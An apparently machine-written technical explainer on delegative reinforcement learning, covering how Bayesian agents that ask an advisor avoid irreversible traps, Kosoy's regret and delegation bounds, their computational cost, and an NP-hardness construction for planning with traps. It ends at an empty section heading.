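# Bayesian agents that delegate to an advisor: computational cost and what practical approximations preserve

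## Agents that ask an advisor, and mistakes that cannot be undone

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts what it does next. Delegative reinforcement learning adds an advisor, typically a person. At any step the agent may let the advisor choose the action, and it then sees the advisor's action and its result. Each such step is called a delegation, or query. In some papers the advisor is called a mentor, an expert or a demonstrator.

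The agent needs an advisor because some mistakes are permanent. Most learning methods with proven performance try everything often enough to find out what works, which makes them useless when the agent cannot recover from an error, such as one that wrecks a spaceship or kills a patient. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves that an agent with a suitable advisor can learn to act almost optimally under such conditions while asking for advice only rarely, provided it can work through an explicit, finite list of hypotheses about the world. That list is far too long for realistic problems, so a practical agent has to approximate, and the proof does not cover the approximation.

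### A machine with two buttons

The standard model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. Kosoy illustrates the problem of permanent mistakes with nearly the smallest MDP that can contain one. It works like a machine with two buttons, *a* and *b*. The machine starts out running and gives a reward of 1 per step while it runs. Button *a* keeps it running. Button *b* breaks it, and the reward is then 0 per step forever, whichever button the agent presses. The broken state is a trap, meaning a state from which the agent can never recover the long-term value it has lost.

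A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Kosoy computes a policy's value using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward *n* steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, and multiplying the sum by 1 − γ puts the total on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99 the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead, so γ close to 1 means long-term planning. Regret is the value of the best policy for the actual world minus the value of the agent's own policy. On the machine, "always press *a*" has value 1. Pressing *b* at once has value only 1 − γ, because only the starting state gives a reward, so the regret is γ. An agent learns a set of possible worlds if its regret shrinks to 0 in every one of them as γ approaches 1.

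In a second world, the buttons have swapped roles. We call the two worlds the *a*-world and the *b*-world, after the safe button in each. The agent can't tell them apart before its first press, so it presses *a* first with the same probability *q* in both. Its regret is at least (1 − *q*)γ in the *a*-world and at least *q*γ in the *b*-world. These bounds add up to γ, so in at least one of the worlds the regret is at least γ/2, however far ahead the agent plans. The first press reveals which world the agent is in, but if it pressed the unsafe button, it learns this too late to avoid the loss.

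Bayesian methods do not solve this problem. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses, which are complete guesses about how the world works. The probabilities before any observation are the prior. After an observation, the agent multiplies each probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the results to sum to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior. If the agent starts with probability one half on each world, then presses *a* and sees the machine still running, it becomes certain that it is in the *a*-world, but it had to press a button to learn this.

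Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the same puzzle "Heaven or Hell" and group the literature by the assumption each work uses to avoid it. The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from every error, because someone periodically resets it or because it can always get back to any state. A less obvious variant measures regret only from the agent's current state, so an agent in the trap counts as successful because nothing it does there matters. Other researchers give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of the catastrophic actions. The least common approach is to give the agent outside help. Assuming recoverability is risky if the assumption is false because, according to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve low regret across sufficiently general classes of worlds eventually enter every trap they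 encounter.

### What one answer changes

Now suppose the agent can also delegate to an advisor who knows the machine. Each hypothesis must then describe the advisor as well as the world. Either *a* is safe and the advisor presses *a*, or *b* is safe and the advisor presses *b*. The agent delegates once and sees the advisor press *a*. The probability that *b* is safe drops to 0, because an advisor who avoids traps would never have pressed *a* in that world, and the machine is still running. Delegating once therefore gives zero regret in both worlds.

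Everything here leans on what the agent may assume about the advisor. Kosoy's condition is that the advisor is sane: it never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some fixed small number ε. That is a low bar for competence. In a world without traps every action is safe, so an advisor who picks at random among ten actions is sane for any ε below 0.1, and an agent that always delegated to it would do as badly as the advisor does. The agent therefore has to ask enough to stay out of traps and then has to stop asking, which is why results in this area report the number of delegations alongside the regret. (The meaning of regret also shifts between papers. Plaut and colleagues measure it against the mentor's performance, not against the best possible policy.)

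### Two ways to act on a posterior

A single answer from the advisor rarely rules out all but one hypothesis. The agent therefore needs a way to choose actions while its posterior is still spread over many hypotheses, which is the case for much of the time it operates.

The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward under the prior, with the value of future learning counted in. To define it, researchers fold the agent's belief into the state. The pair of state *s* and belief β changes according to known rules, so it forms an ordinary, if enormous, decision process, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equation for its value:

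V(s, β) = maxₓ [ R(s, x) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, β, x) V(s′, β′) ]

Here *x* ranges over the actions, the sum runs over possible next states *s′*, and β′ is the posterior after seeing *s′*. Because the right-hand side uses β′, the value of an informative action includes the better decisions it makes possible. If the agent gives the *a*-world probability *p*, then on the 0-to-1 scale pressing *a* is worth (1 − γ) + γ*p* and delegating is worth 1. A Bayes-optimal agent that can ask without penalty will therefore ask unless it is already certain.

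Without an advisor, a Bayes-optimal agent may choose not to find out whether an uncertain action is better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another either never gives a reward (prior probability one half) or gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, one more try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again, even though it might have started to give a reward at step 101.

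Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is much simpler. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, updates, and draws again. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for this method in worlds that restart at fixed intervals. They stress that the agent has to solve only one ordinary MDP per interval, and they state that the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of Bayes-optimality. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, compare the two on a small grid with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the candidate cells in a sensible order, and from the second 15-step episode on it performs as well as an agent that knows the goal. The posterior-sampling agent picks a candidate cell, walks straight to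 it, and then picks another. It often crosses ground it has already covered and needs six episodes to perform as well, though on this grid the repetition wastes time and does no other harm.

### Why posterior sampling walks into traps

A variation on the two-button machine shows what happens when a mistake cannot be undone. Button *a* reliably gives a reward of 0.9 per step. Button *b* either upgrades the machine, after which the reward is 1 per step forever, or breaks it, after which the reward is 0 forever. The agent gives the upgrade a probability of 1%, but *b* in fact breaks the machine. A Bayes-optimal agent without an advisor expects roughly 0.9 per step from *a* and roughly 0.01 from *b*, so it never presses *b*. Under posterior sampling, the agent has a 1% chance of sampling "upgrade" on each draw, and it presses *b* when it does. Pressing *a* gives it no information about *b*, so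 the 1% never shrinks. The chance that the machine still works is about 37% after 100 draws and under 1% after 500, and it tends to zero.

So the fault comes from how posterior sampling learns. A false hypothesis that predicts high reward loses probability only when the agent acts on it and the reward does not come. This is tolerable when a failed test does little harm. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a choice between one action that always gives a reward slightly below 1 and *n* others, of which exactly one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. Suppose there are 100 uncertain actions, the certain reward is 0.99 and the discount factor is 0.9. Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the certain reward and forgoes about 1 unit, while posterior sampling tries the uncertain actions and forgoes about 50.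 If the actions that give nothing were traps, the agent could not recover from its first failed test. The forum post *computational complexity of rl with traps* describes posterior sampling as "more or less guaranteed to walk into any trap given enough time".

A cleverer exploration rule would not do better if it had to work everywhere. Cohen and colleagues consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable world, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The value of such an agent's policy must converge to the best value attainable from the agent's current situation, so even an agent stuck in a trap meets the requirement. They prove that, if the true world offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the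 agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since for a capable agent in the real world it would be a drastic loss of capacity.

The proof uses a lemma that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it tries some behaviour only *n* times, though the opportunity keeps coming back. There is a computable world that matches the real one in every observation so far, but in which attempt *n* + 1 brings maximal reward forever. In that world the agent would forever pass up the best option, which contradicts its optimality. So it must try the behaviour infinitely often. If destruction stays accessible, some behaviour has at least a fixed positive chance of causing it each time, so repeating that behaviour forever is certain to cause it eventually.

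A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time, and Cohen and colleagues count posterior sampling among these. Leike and colleagues had proved a related property, that the expected shortfall of posterior sampling tends to zero, but had left open whether it becomes optimal on average over time. They note that an agent with this sort of optimality "has to explore all the traps", because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

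The theorem is limited because "every computable world" includes worlds whose laws change tomorrow, and an agent with a narrower prior need not test for all of them. But a narrower prior does not solve the two-button machine, where two possible worlds are enough to defeat every learner. The theorem does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent can stop exploring. Whether it stops at the right time depends on its prior, and on the original machine, with no advisor, it still breaks the machine in one of the two worlds. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes how agents should behave around traps as a big open question for learning theory.

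Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent should leave exploration to a mentor. Suppose the agent on the machine with the possible upgrade has a sane advisor, with ε = 0.1. The advisor would press *b* more than one time in ten if it were an upgrade, and never if it broke the machine. Each time the agent delegates and sees the advisor press *a*, the odds on "upgrade" fall by at least a tenth. After 44 such answers they have fallen at least a hundredfold, and the agent has not had to press *b* to learn this. Kosoy's agent is, in outline, posterior sampling with a check that makes it ask before taking an action it cannot yet confirm is safe.

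### Inference cost and planning cost

An exact Bayesian agent has two separate computational demands. One is inference, which means keeping the posterior up to date. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts about the world give more than a million hypotheses, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. The agent has to revise the probability of every hypothesis after each observation. Structure in the prior can help, but *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes repeated use of Bayes's rule as computationally demanding for all but the simplest priors. Plaut and colleagues raise the same problem with Kosoy's method. They say it needs a posterior that nobody can compute without strong assumptions, and that Kosoy assumes a finite number of hypotheses.

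Choosing actions that allow for future learning requires planning over beliefs, which takes computation even if the agent is given the exact posterior. Each sequence of actions and observations can lead to a different belief. With two actions and two possible outcomes per step, there are about a million such sequences over ten steps and about a trillion over twenty. *EUBRL* (2025) says exact Bayesian planning is typically intractable because the combined space of states and beliefs is too large to enumerate. Zintgraf and colleagues list updating beliefs and planning over them as separate obstacles, each often intractable on its own.

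Posterior sampling simplifies planning to solving one ordinary MDP at a time, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for inference. In worlds without traps, its performance approaches Bayes-optimality in the long run and the computation is weakly feasible, meaning it takes time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and explicitly listed hypotheses. With traps, its performance may never approach Bayes-optimality, and *computational complexity of rl with traps* adds that the planning problem itself is then NP-hard. *EUBRL* describes another shortcut, freezing the belief while planning. This makes planning easy but ignores the value of information, so an agent that loses reward by asking for advice has no reason to ask when the answer would only help with later decisions.

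Approximate inference can discard a hypothesis too early or keep it too long. If an approximate posterior drops the *b*-world before the advisor has pressed anything, the agent presses *a* with complete confidence. If it is in fact in the *b*-world, this breaks the machine, and no later evidence can undo the damage. An approximation that keeps hypotheses the evidence has already ruled out would not break the machine, but the agent might go on asking forever. For any approximation of the exact posterior or the exact plan, we therefore need to check whether the agent still avoids traps and whether the number of delegations stays bounded.

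## The delegating algorithm, its proved guarantee and what it costs to run

The agent in Kosoy's paper starts with an explicit list of N hypotheses, each with probability 1/N. A hypothesis pairs the transition rule of an MDP with an advisor policy, which gives the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state. All the hypotheses share the same finite sets of states and actions, the same starting state and the same reward for each state. So the agent knows from the start that a broken machine earns nothing, but it doesn't know which button breaks it.

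Before its first step, the agent also needs, for each hypothesis, a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Where several actions tie, the policy uses one that the advisor would take with probability above ε under the same hypothesis. Sanity guarantees that such an action exists.

### How the agent decides

The agent has two settings, an interval length T and a cut-off probability η. It then repeats these steps:

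1. At the start of each interval of T steps, draw one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities.
2. At each step, look up the optimal action under the drawn hypothesis and propose it.
3. Run the safety check. Go through every hypothesis that still has positive probability, and see whether its advisor policy gives the proposed action probability zero in the current state.
4. If no hypothesis does, take the action. If even one does, delegate.
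5. Observe the new state, and the advisor's action if there was one, and update the probability of every hypothesis by Bayes's rule.
6. Set every probability below η to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1.

If the agent drops its drawn hypothesis in the middle of an interval, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when no action passes. The check requires no effort from the advisor, because the agent consults only its models of the advisor.

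In the original two-button machine, the agent's two hypotheses are the *a*-world and the *b*-world. If the *a*-world is the true one, the agent delegates exactly once, whichever world it draws first. If it draws the *b*-world, it proposes *b*, but it delegates because an advisor in the *a*-world would never press *b*. The advisor presses *a*, which rules out the *b*-world. For the rest of the interval the agent takes whatever passes the check, which is *a*, and from the next interval on it always draws the *a*-world. If it draws the *a*-world first, it also delegates, because an advisor in the *b*-world would never press *a*.

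The cut-off η matters on the machine where *b* brings either an upgrade or a breakdown. Suppose the agent gives "upgrade" and "break" probability one half each, with η = 0.01. Under "upgrade", the advisor presses *b* one time in ten and otherwise presses *a*, which is also safe because the upgrade remains available. Under "break", the advisor always presses *a*. When the agent draws "break", it proposes *a* and acts alone, because the advisor might press *a* under both hypotheses. When it draws "upgrade", it proposes *b*, which fails the check because the advisor never presses *b* under "break", so the agent delegates.

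If *b* breaks the machine, the advisor answers *a* every time. After 44 answers, the probability of "upgrade" falls below the cut-off, so the agent drops that hypothesis and never asks again. Without the cut-off, "upgrade" would keep a tiny probability, and the agent would ask again whenever it drew that hypothesis.

The cut-off can make the agent discard the true hypothesis. If *b* really is an upgrade, the advisor still has a 0.9⁴⁴ chance, just under 1%, of pressing *a* 44 times in a row. The agent then drops the hypothesis that *b* is better and gets 0.9 per step instead of 1. That loss is small, but on another machine the dropped hypothesis could have been the only one that blocked a fatal action. Kosoy accepts this risk and says the cut-off is what lets the agent take calculated risks.

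### The bounds on regret and delegations

Kosoy's main theorem covers any choice of η and T, provided γ is close enough to 1 for the long-term optimal policies to be optimal. Take each of the N hypotheses in turn as the truth and average the agent's regret over them. The average is at most

C · [ ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ) · T · ln N / η) + (1 − γ) · T · (ln N / η²) · (1/ε + A) ]

Here A is the number of actions, and C is a constant that is the same for every problem, though the proof does not include its value. A reversible mistake loses at most roughly t steps' worth of full reward. Formally, t is the largest rate at which any state's optimal value changes as the discount factor varies between γ and 1, averaged over the hypotheses.

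Inside the brackets, ηN comes from the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The t/T term comes from changing plans, since the agent may start an interval badly placed for its new plan, and shorter intervals mean more changes. The square root covers the reward the agent loses by following a false hypothesis before enough evidence accumulates against it. The rest comes from delegating to an advisor who may choose a safe but poor action.

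For the number of delegations, the theorem gives a probability. For any number K, the chance that the agent delegates more than K times, again averaged over the hypotheses, is at most

C · [ ηN + (ln N / (Kη)) · (1/ε + A) ]

The count covers the agent's entire unending run, including everything beyond its planning horizon.

The settings pull against each other. A small η protects the truth but prolongs the asking, and a long interval saves on changes of plan but keeps the agent on a false hypothesis for longer. Kosoy balances them by letting η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If we ignore every factor except γ, a planning horizon of 10⁸ steps gives η = 0.01 and T = 100. With this choice, and whichever hypothesis is true, the regret is at most

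C · [ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ) ]^(1/4)

and the chance of more than K delegations is at most this same amount plus

(C/K) · [ N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + A)³ / (1 − γ) ]^(1/4)

A horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the regret bound to a tenth and allows ten times as many delegations, which is a much smaller share of the steps. Increasing K reduces only the second amount. The first remains however many delegations we allow, because an agent that has dropped the true hypothesis may keep delegating indefinitely.

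Because η and T depend on γ, the programmer has to fix the planning horizon in advance. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that lengthens its horizon as it runs.

### Why the asking stops

The agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, starts at ln N when N hypotheses are equally likely, and it cannot fall below zero. Kosoy shows that each delegation reduces this entropy by at least a fixed amount on average, so the expected number of delegations is bounded.

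When a proposed action fails the check, the surviving hypotheses disagree about it. Under the drawn hypothesis the advisor takes that action with probability above ε, and under at least one other hypothesis the advisor never takes it. Both have probability at least η, because the agent has dropped everything below that. The advisor's choice is therefore evidence whichever way it goes. If the advisor takes the proposed action, the agent can rule out every hypothesis that excluded it. If the advisor does something else, the drawn hypothesis becomes less likely. The expected fall in entropy is at least

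η · ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))

which for small ε is roughly a third of ηε. Dividing ln N by this amount gives an expected number of delegations of order ln N / (ηε). The bound is loose. For the upgrade machine, with ε at about 0.1, it allows some 1,800 delegations, against the 44 that the agent needed.

A similar argument limits the reward lost to false hypotheses. If the rewards the agent expects over an interval depend on which hypothesis is true, the agent learns from them. Otherwise, the drawn policy is as good as the right one and the agent loses nothing. Kosoy expresses this as an inequality in which the square of the expected loss is at most the information gained divided by 2η.

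The proof that the agent avoids traps requires no counting. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, every action the agent takes alone has passed a check against the true advisor policy, so the real advisor might have taken it. A sane advisor takes only safe actions, so the agent's action is safe too. An action is safe if it does not lower, on average, the best long-term value the agent can still attain. If every available operation carries a 1% risk of killing the patient and they are otherwise equally good, all of them count as safe, so the theorem protects only against avoidable disasters.

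Dropping hypotheses makes the agent's probabilities differ from the true posterior. Kosoy handles this by imagining a second agent that receives an extra signal, which reveals the true hypothesis whenever this agent is about to drop it. The information argument holds exactly for the imaginary agent, and the real one behaves differently only if it drops the true hypothesis. Each time the real agent drops something, the chance that the true hypothesis's probability has fallen below η is at most η. This can happen at most N − 1 times, so the total risk is at most η(N − 1), which gives the ηN in the theorem.

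### Four conditions

The proof relies on four conditions, which any approximation has to meet or replace:

1. The true hypothesis is on the list, and the agent does not drop it.
2. The advisor models contain exact zeros, so that each hypothesis settles which actions the advisor would never take.
3. The advisor is sane.
4. The agent has a long-term optimal policy for every hypothesis on the list.

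Condition 1 requires the list to include a hypothesis with exactly the right transition rule and advisor policy, so a list that pairs the right world with a slightly wrong advisor does not meet it. The theorem does not cover agents whose list contains only a close match, which is usually all that a small ensemble of models standing in for the list will contain. The condition also requires correct probabilities, since the limit on the risk of dropping the truth assumes that a hypothesis with probability below η is true less than a fraction η of the time. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a wider research programme, treats the absence of the true hypothesis as a problem in its own right. A realistic agent can only use hypotheses simple enough to compute with, and the real world may not match any of them.

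Condition 2 is the easiest to violate by accident. Suppose the programmer of the two-button agent, as a precaution, gives each model of the advisor a slip rate of one in a thousand. No action then has probability exactly zero, so every proposal passes the check and the agent never delegates. It breaks the machine on its first press with probability one half. Neural networks that use softmax to turn scores into probabilities cause the same problem, because they give every action some positive probability. An incorrect zero is also harmful, because if the real advisor once does something that the true hypothesis rules out, the agent immediately eliminates that hypothesis. If the same observation eliminates every other hypothesis as well, the update divides by zero, and the proof no longer constrains what the agent does.

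The zeros are useful only because of condition 3. The agent has reason to avoid any action the advisor never takes, and it treats any action the advisor might take as safe. If the advisor sometimes enters traps, the actions that lead to them will pass the check.

The planning happens in condition 4 and is deliberately limited to solving N ordinary MDPs, one for each hypothesis. The agent never plans over beliefs. Solving an ordinary MDP takes time polynomial in its number of states, but a detailed model of the world can have too many states for this to be practical. For example, thirty objects that can each be in one of ten conditions give 10³⁰ states.

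### What a million hypotheses cost

At each step the agent loops over the whole list to run the check, again to update, and again to apply the cut-off. If it has lost its drawn hypothesis, it may have to run the check for every action. For a fixed number of actions, the work per step is therefore proportional to N, and the method is weakly feasible.

Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million hypotheses, which need only a few million simple operations per step, and a modern computer can do this easily. Storage is harder but still possible. With 100 states and 10 actions, each transition rule is a table of 100,000 numbers, so the whole list contains about 10¹¹ numbers. Forty facts would multiply both the computation and the storage by another million, and with a hundred facts no computer could handle the list. The post *computational complexity of rl with traps* likewise concludes that ordinary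 posterior sampling with an explicit list as its prior is practical only for a small number of small MDPs.

The guarantee weakens long before the computer runs out of memory. Kosoy's final bounds require

γ ≥ 1 − ((t + 1)³ / (N² · ln N)) · min(ε, 1/A)

which ensures that the interval T comes out at one step or more. Take ε = 0.1 and at most ten actions. For a million hypotheses, N² · ln N is about 1.5 × 10¹³, so the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) has to be at least 1.5 × 10¹⁴ steps divided by (t + 1)³. At one step per second and with t = 0, that is nearly five million years. If t is 99, it comes down to about five years, though a larger t also makes the regret bound worse.

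Even when this requirement is met, the bound can be uninformative, because regret lies between 0 and 1 and the bound can exceed 1. With C = 1 (an illustrative value), t = 0 and ten actions, the factor that multiplies (1 − γ)^(1/4) is about 4.4 billion. The bound then drops below 1 only when the horizon exceeds roughly 4 × 10³⁸ steps, and reaching 0.1 requires a horizon 10,000 times longer.

The required horizon is so long because of the factor N⁶, most of which comes from bounding the regret for each hypothesis separately. All the regret could fall on a single one of the N hypotheses, so the bound for each is N times the bound on the average. Moving this factor of N inside the fourth root turns N² into N⁶. If the designer only needs good average performance under the prior, the bound becomes informative at a horizon of about 3 × 10¹⁴ steps.

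The limit on expected delegations, ln N / (ηε), has a similar problem. It grows faster than ln N because η must shrink as N grows. Every hypothesis starts at probability 1/N, so η has to be below 1/N, or the agent would drop the entire list after an uninformative first step. Keeping ηN at 0.01 with a million hypotheses requires η of about 10⁻⁸, which puts the limit at about 38 billion delegations, more than any human advisor could answer.

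All of these are upper bounds, and the agent may do far better. On the two-button machine, with C = 1 and ε near one half, the regret bound is uninformative for horizons under about 180 steps, yet the agent has no regret at any horizon. But the arithmetic does show that the theorem, as it stands, cannot be used to certify an agent with even a few dozen independent uncertainties. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, use a different method that needs no posterior, and prove that regret grows more slowly than time in any MDP.

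### Earlier versions with a better advisor

The 2019 theorem addresses an easier problem than Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), but assumes a much less capable advisor. In the 2017 paper, only the advisor can see the rewards, the world need not be an MDP, and the list of hypotheses may be infinite. The advisor there may err, but its preference for better actions must have a strength that grows faster than t^(2/3), where t now stands for the planning horizon.

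In the comments, Kosoy gives an example with three actions, where one is a trap, one earns nothing and one earns 1 per step. The advisor's probability of taking the trap must shrink exponentially as the horizon grows, but the advisor needs only a slight preference for the rewarding action over the useless one. An agent that always delegated would get about half of the available reward. Suppose the agent starts with six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the three roles to the three actions. Over a horizon of t steps, it delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times, or about 10,000 times in a million steps, and then always takes the action the advisor picked most often.

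In this version, the agent computes each action's expected loss under its current beliefs and delegates if no action has a loss below a threshold that shrinks as the horizon grows. This rule contains no exact zeros and is a workable replacement for condition 2, but it requires an advisor whose care increases with the stakes. According to one comment on the post, the exponent 2/3 balances the loss from the agent's own poor choices, which grows with a looser threshold, against the loss from the advisor's, which grows with a tighter one.

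*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also shows that if any method learns a countable list of hypotheses, a Bayes-optimal agent learns it too, as long as its prior gives each hypothesis a positive probability. The Bayes-optimal agent has the lowest average regret under the prior, and since regret is never negative, a low average keeps the regret low under each hypothesis. The 2019 regret bound therefore carries over to a Bayes-optimal agent with the same advisor, but the limit on delegations does not, because such an agent has no reason to limit delegations that don't reduce its reward.

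The other result is that an infinite list is learnable whenever every finite part of it is. The agent considers more of the list as its horizon grows. This removes the restriction to finite N but gives no rate, and the agent may need an enormous horizon before it begins to do well in a given world.

Later in 2017 Kosoy found that a merely sane advisor was enough in finite MDPs with visible rewards. Total regret then grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the better advisor, so the weaker assumption slows learning. Kosoy also allowed for corrupt states, in which the advice and the reward signal stop being reliable. The agent stays out of them if the advisor, starting from an uncorrupted state, never leads it into one. Kosoy called this condition unrealistic for human advisors, because it assumes that they can already avoid any catastrophe.

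The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, says in its announcement, *New paper* (2019), that the 2019 paper leaves out the results on corruption for lack of space. The paper also leaves out a variant in which the agent averts catastrophes that the advisor could not avert alone. MIRI concedes that the models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

### Replacing the number of hypotheses

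The number of hypotheses, N, is a crude measure of how much an agent has to learn. A million hypotheses that differ in twenty simple facts should be easier to tell apart than a million unrelated ones. Kosoy began a series of essays that aimed to replace N in the delegation bound with two finer quantities.

One is the entropy of the prior, which is at most ln N and is lower if the prior favours some hypotheses over others. The other is the prediction dimension, the length of the longest series of experiments in which each outcome is still open given all the outcomes before it. It is always smaller than N, and sometimes far smaller. For example, in a grid of cells that are each on or off, a cell's next condition might depend only on the agent's action and on the three-by-three block around it. A 100-by-100 grid has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, but with four actions the dimension is at most 2,560 for a grid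 of any size, because the agent has to learn only the local rule.

The gain is easiest to see when every choice pays off at once. Suppose there are twenty harmless buttons, each of which either always pays 1 or never pays. The number of hypotheses is again about a million, but the entropy H is only 13.9 and the dimension D is 20. Kosoy's argument gives posterior sampling a regret of at most

4 · √(D · H · (1 − γ) / ln 2)

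which here equals 80 · √(1 − γ). This falls below 1 once the horizon passes 6,400 steps.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example that shows why a bound needs more than entropy. An agent types a password one bit at a time, and a wrong password sends it back to the beginning. With twenty bits, the entropy is the same 13.9, the game takes only a few lines to describe, and the agent can get from any state to any other in about twenty steps. But it needs on the order of a million attempts to find the password, so no bound that depends only on description length and the distance between states can be right for this game. The prediction dimension does reflect the difficulty and is about a million, because a failed attempt does not settle whether the next one will work. The finer bound therefore does not help in worlds of this kind.

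The first essay, which contains the results on entropy and dimension, has no advisor and assumes deterministic worlds without traps. Kosoy planned to extend it to random transitions, with a somewhat weaker bound, and eventually to the delegating agent, but no such bound for delegation seems to have appeared. The bound in the 2019 paper still depends on the number of hypotheses, and Kosoy leaves bounds in terms of states and actions to future work. Four years later, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still listed traps as an open problem, including the question of how to define a rate of learning in a world that has them.

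## Proofs that optimal planning is intractable when there are traps

Kosoy's delegating agent solves one ordinary MDP per hypothesis and never plans over its own future beliefs. A Bayes-optimal agent does plan over them, so it can work out which risks are worth taking and which facts to learn first. If a computer could find the Bayes-optimal plan, or one nearly as good, in reasonable time, there would be much less need for an algorithm with a safety check.

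Suppose the hypotheses are given as an explicit list of small MDPs, some with traps. Kosoy posed as an open problem whether there is a weakly feasible algorithm whose expected reward approaches that of the Bayes-optimal policy as γ approaches 1. The hardness results she knew of covered only random worlds and only exact optimality, and she wrote that neither answer would surprise her much.

An answer obtained through a question-and-answer site for theoretical computer science shows that planning is NP-hard even if every hypothesis is deterministic, meaning that each action has a single certain result. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield polynomial-time algorithms for a huge family of puzzles and scheduling problems, which most computer scientists consider impossible. With N hypotheses, an efficient algorithm cannot guarantee an error smaller than some constant divided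 by N.

### A machine built from a logic puzzle

A small construction illustrates where the difficulty comes from. It differs from the published proofs, but a reader can check every step by hand.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle. It has *n* true-or-false variables and *m* clauses, each naming three different variables, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₄". The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

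A machine has a row of *n* stations, one per variable, and two buttons, "true" and "false". One of the *m* clauses is secretly selected. If a press makes that clause true, the machine jumps to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Otherwise it moves to the next station, and after the last station it falls into a trap that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent has one hypothesis per clause, all equally likely. The problem has *n* + 2 states, two actions and *m* hypotheses, so its full description is short.

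The agent sees which station it is at. Whenever it is still in the row after a press, it can rule out every clause that its choices have made true. This information can't change its plan, because as long as anything remains to be decided, the history contains only the agent's own presses and an unbroken row of stations, which the agent could predict. A deterministic plan is therefore a list of *n* truth values. A randomised plan is a mixture of such lists, so it can't beat the best list in the mixture.

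An assignment that satisfies a fraction *f* of the clauses has a value between *f*γⁿ and *f*γ, depending on how soon the reward starts. With 100 stations and a planning horizon of 100,000 steps, the delay lowers the value by at most about 0.1%. So, up to that small correction, the Bayes-optimal plan is the assignment that satisfies the most clauses.

If no assignment satisfies all *m* clauses, every plan fails under at least one hypothesis, so the best value is at most 1 − 1/*m*. A planner with an error well below 1/*m* would therefore solve 3-SAT. That gives a bound of the same form as the one Kosoy reported.

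A theorem by Johan Håstad makes the bound much stronger. He proved that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles with a perfect solution from puzzles in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 of the clauses plus a small fixed margin. So no efficient planner can guarantee a value that exceeds 7/8 by any fixed margin, even when a plan with value close to 1 exists. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) uses the same theorem for a different learning problem.

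An agent can average 7/8 without planning by flipping a coin at every station. A given clause then fails only if all three of its variables come out wrong, which happens one time in eight. Efficient planning on this machine can't be guaranteed to do noticeably better than these coin flips.

The guarantee gets worse if we put several such machines in a row, each with its own secret clause, so that success on one starts the next. What the agent learns on one machine doesn't help with the next, so the values multiply. An efficient agent can guarantee only about 0.51 with five machines and about 0.09 with eighteen, while the best plan may still be worth nearly 1. The list grows to *m*⁵ or *m*¹⁸ hypotheses, which is polynomial but absurdly large in practice. Kosoy has since asked for an efficient algorithm that guarantees a share of the Bayes-optimal value, and for a proof that no efficient algorithm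 can do much better. If this multiplication argument is right, that share can't be a constant that holds for every prior with traps.

This argument depends on the trap. If the machine returned to the first station after the last one, the agent could press "true" at every station on the first pass and "false" at every station on the second. Any clause with an un-negated variable would be satisfied on the first pass, and any other clause on the second, so the agent would reach the reward within 2*n* steps whatever the secret clause is. Over a long horizon, the loss would be negligible.

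### A proof from 1994

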